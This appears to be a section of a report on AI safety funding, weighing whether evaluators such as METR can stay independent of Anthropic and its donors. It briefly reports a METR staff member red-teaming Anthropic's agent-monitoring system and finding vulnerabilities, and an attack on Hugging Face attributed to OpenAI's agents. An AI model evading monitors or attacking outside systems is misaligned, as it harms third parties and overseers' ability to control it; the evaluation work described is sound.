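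### Can evaluators be independent of AI companies?

The argument about conflicts of interest has centred on METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have.

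Days later, the Substack author Kevin Bass attacked the idea in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that METR depends on this money. He said the same money funds the Tarbell Center, whose journalists write about AI's dangers, so Anthropic's network sells both "the problem" and "the solution". He concluded that METR is on Anthropic's payroll and called for a congressional investigation.

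Protos did not check his claims, and some of them look wrong or exaggerated. His figure of more than $7.7 billion for the shares equals 0.8% of Anthropic at its May valuation. Forbes gave 0.8% as an upper limit, so he seems to have treated a maximum as an estimate. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its public list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. However, the list is incomplete and includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some of Moskovitz's money may still reach METR indirectly.

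METR has also published findings that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is evidence that METR doesn't simply endorse Anthropic's work, though it doesn't prove that METR is impartial.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more convincing case, because it doesn't rely on tracing money through several organisations. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw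 any authority it gives METR.

Anthropic has since addressed part of this criticism. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information only, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

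Amodei compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic volunteered for this scheme and could presumably end it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. Six people also can't closely examine most of what a company with 5,300 employees does.

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving defends philanthropy's role by arguing that governments move too slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. TNW quotes him as saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The best evidence for his argument is the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, on which METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. A government inquiry would probably have taken longer.

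Berger's argument is a good reason for donors to pay for such work now, but doing so doesn't make the evaluators independent. Government money would make them more independent, because it doesn't depend on AI share prices. METR already gets some from the AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

### Rules that protect independence

Funders and grantees have adopted several different rules.

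| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving by default donates the shares from its AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation | Profiting from companies that its policy grants could affect | The Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna already had |
| Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees | Direct influence by those companies | Gifts from outside investors in the companies |
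| METR takes no money from AI companies and no gifts made or directed by employees of the leading ones | The same, including employees' gifts through donor-advised funds | Free use of AI models, personal ties, and donors who own AI shares |
| FAR.AI charges AI companies for consulting | Using donations to subsidise companies | Income from companies whose models it studies |
| Epoch AI names donors who give $70,000 or more | Large secret gifts | Dependence on one funder |

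Coefficient's rule is unusual because the shares go to a charity that has nothing to do with AI, but Coefficient still has some interest in their value. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) granted the Against Malaria Foundation $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the donated shares became very valuable, Coefficient could give the charity less cash and spend the savings on something else. This incentive is much weaker than the one created by owning the shares, and the arrangement would be worth copying.

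METR's founder, Barnes, once described a looser rule, under which METR would take donations from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The current ban is simpler to enforce and easier for outsiders to trust. But METR still accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies it assesses. It could hardly test their models without access, though it could pay to use them.

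FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* says that its consulting has strict independence safeguards and that it discounts its fees for non-profits and public bodies. Charging companies for research makes sense if donors would otherwise pay for it, but a group that earns fees from a company has some reason to keep it happy.

Disclosing donors doesn't by itself make a group less dependent on them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the new three-year grant, so it is probably the first yearly payment. Readers of Epoch's research can see who pays for it, but Epoch would still have to shrink if Coefficient stopped funding it.

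None of these rules excludes donors who became rich by investing in AI companies. An evaluator could refuse their money too, but that would rule out many of the field's largest funders.

### How independence limits growth

METR and Astralis can't take any of the roughly $97 billion that Anthropic and its employees are expected to give, which may be the field's largest new source of money before 2030. If other groups that test or criticise AI companies adopt the same rule, they will need established donors to pay for their growth. Donors could partly solve this by dividing up the work. For example, Anthropic employees could pay for training programmes and basic research, which would free other funders' money for evaluators and policy groups.

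Another constraint is that many grantees want only a minority of their money from any one donor, so Coefficient can't expand the field alone. Not every group has such a cap, but if all of them limited Coefficient to half of their budgets, it could give at most as much as all other funders combined. On Manifund's figures for 2026, that would be about $850 million, less than the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit. If the four rough estimates are double the true amounts, the maximum would be about $530 million.

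Recipients also risk losing money when a donor objects to something they say. The applicant whose recommendation the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew in October had already received a fast grant, but the donors refused to pay the rest. The company that runs the process also says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". Donors are entitled to set standards, but this one is vague enough that applicants may also avoid legitimate criticism. If the field had more donors, a group that lost one grant would have a better chance of replacing it.

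Political opponents have increasingly attacked the funders. In February 2026, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* criticised Coefficient Giving for past grants on criminal justice, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice between 2016 and 2018. Coefficient replied that the projects were meant to improve public safety and reduce government spending, and that it had stopped making such grants in 2021. The grants were unrelated to AI, but because Coefficient funds so much of the field, attacks on its other grants can make AI safety groups look partisan, especially to the conservatives they need to persuade.

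The attacks in the autumn were about AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a Washington Examiner article, made a complaint similar to Bass's. The Stanford Review, a student publication, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. It cited shared funders, past jobs, political donations and even accounts on the same online forum. These links show that the people involved belong to a small network, which is a fair criticism, but they are weak evidence of a secret plan. The article also noted that Anthropic is the top campaign contributor to Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to double the budget of America's AI testing centre. So even public funding for AI safety can attract the same suspicion.

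Some criticism comes from people who support the field's aims. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political action committees. Anthropic is its only publicly disclosed donor, but the company gave its $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. Such secrecy is legal and common in American politics, but it is awkward for a group that lists transparency as a top priority, and it makes accusations of hidden influence easier to believe.

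Leicht, in *The Flood*, worries that newly rich AI employees will make this problem worse. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and most of them favour similar tactics. Large donations to those groups could provoke opponents and discourage politicians from talking about AI at all, as some high-profile industry spending already has. Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of organisations that can work with candidates in both parties. That would be politically safer than giving the existing groups more money, but slower.

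The attacks have not visibly stopped the field from growing. Anthropic gave METR its new access after Bass's post, and Coefficient has kept its plan to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The effect on new donors is harder to see, because people who decide not to give rarely say so.
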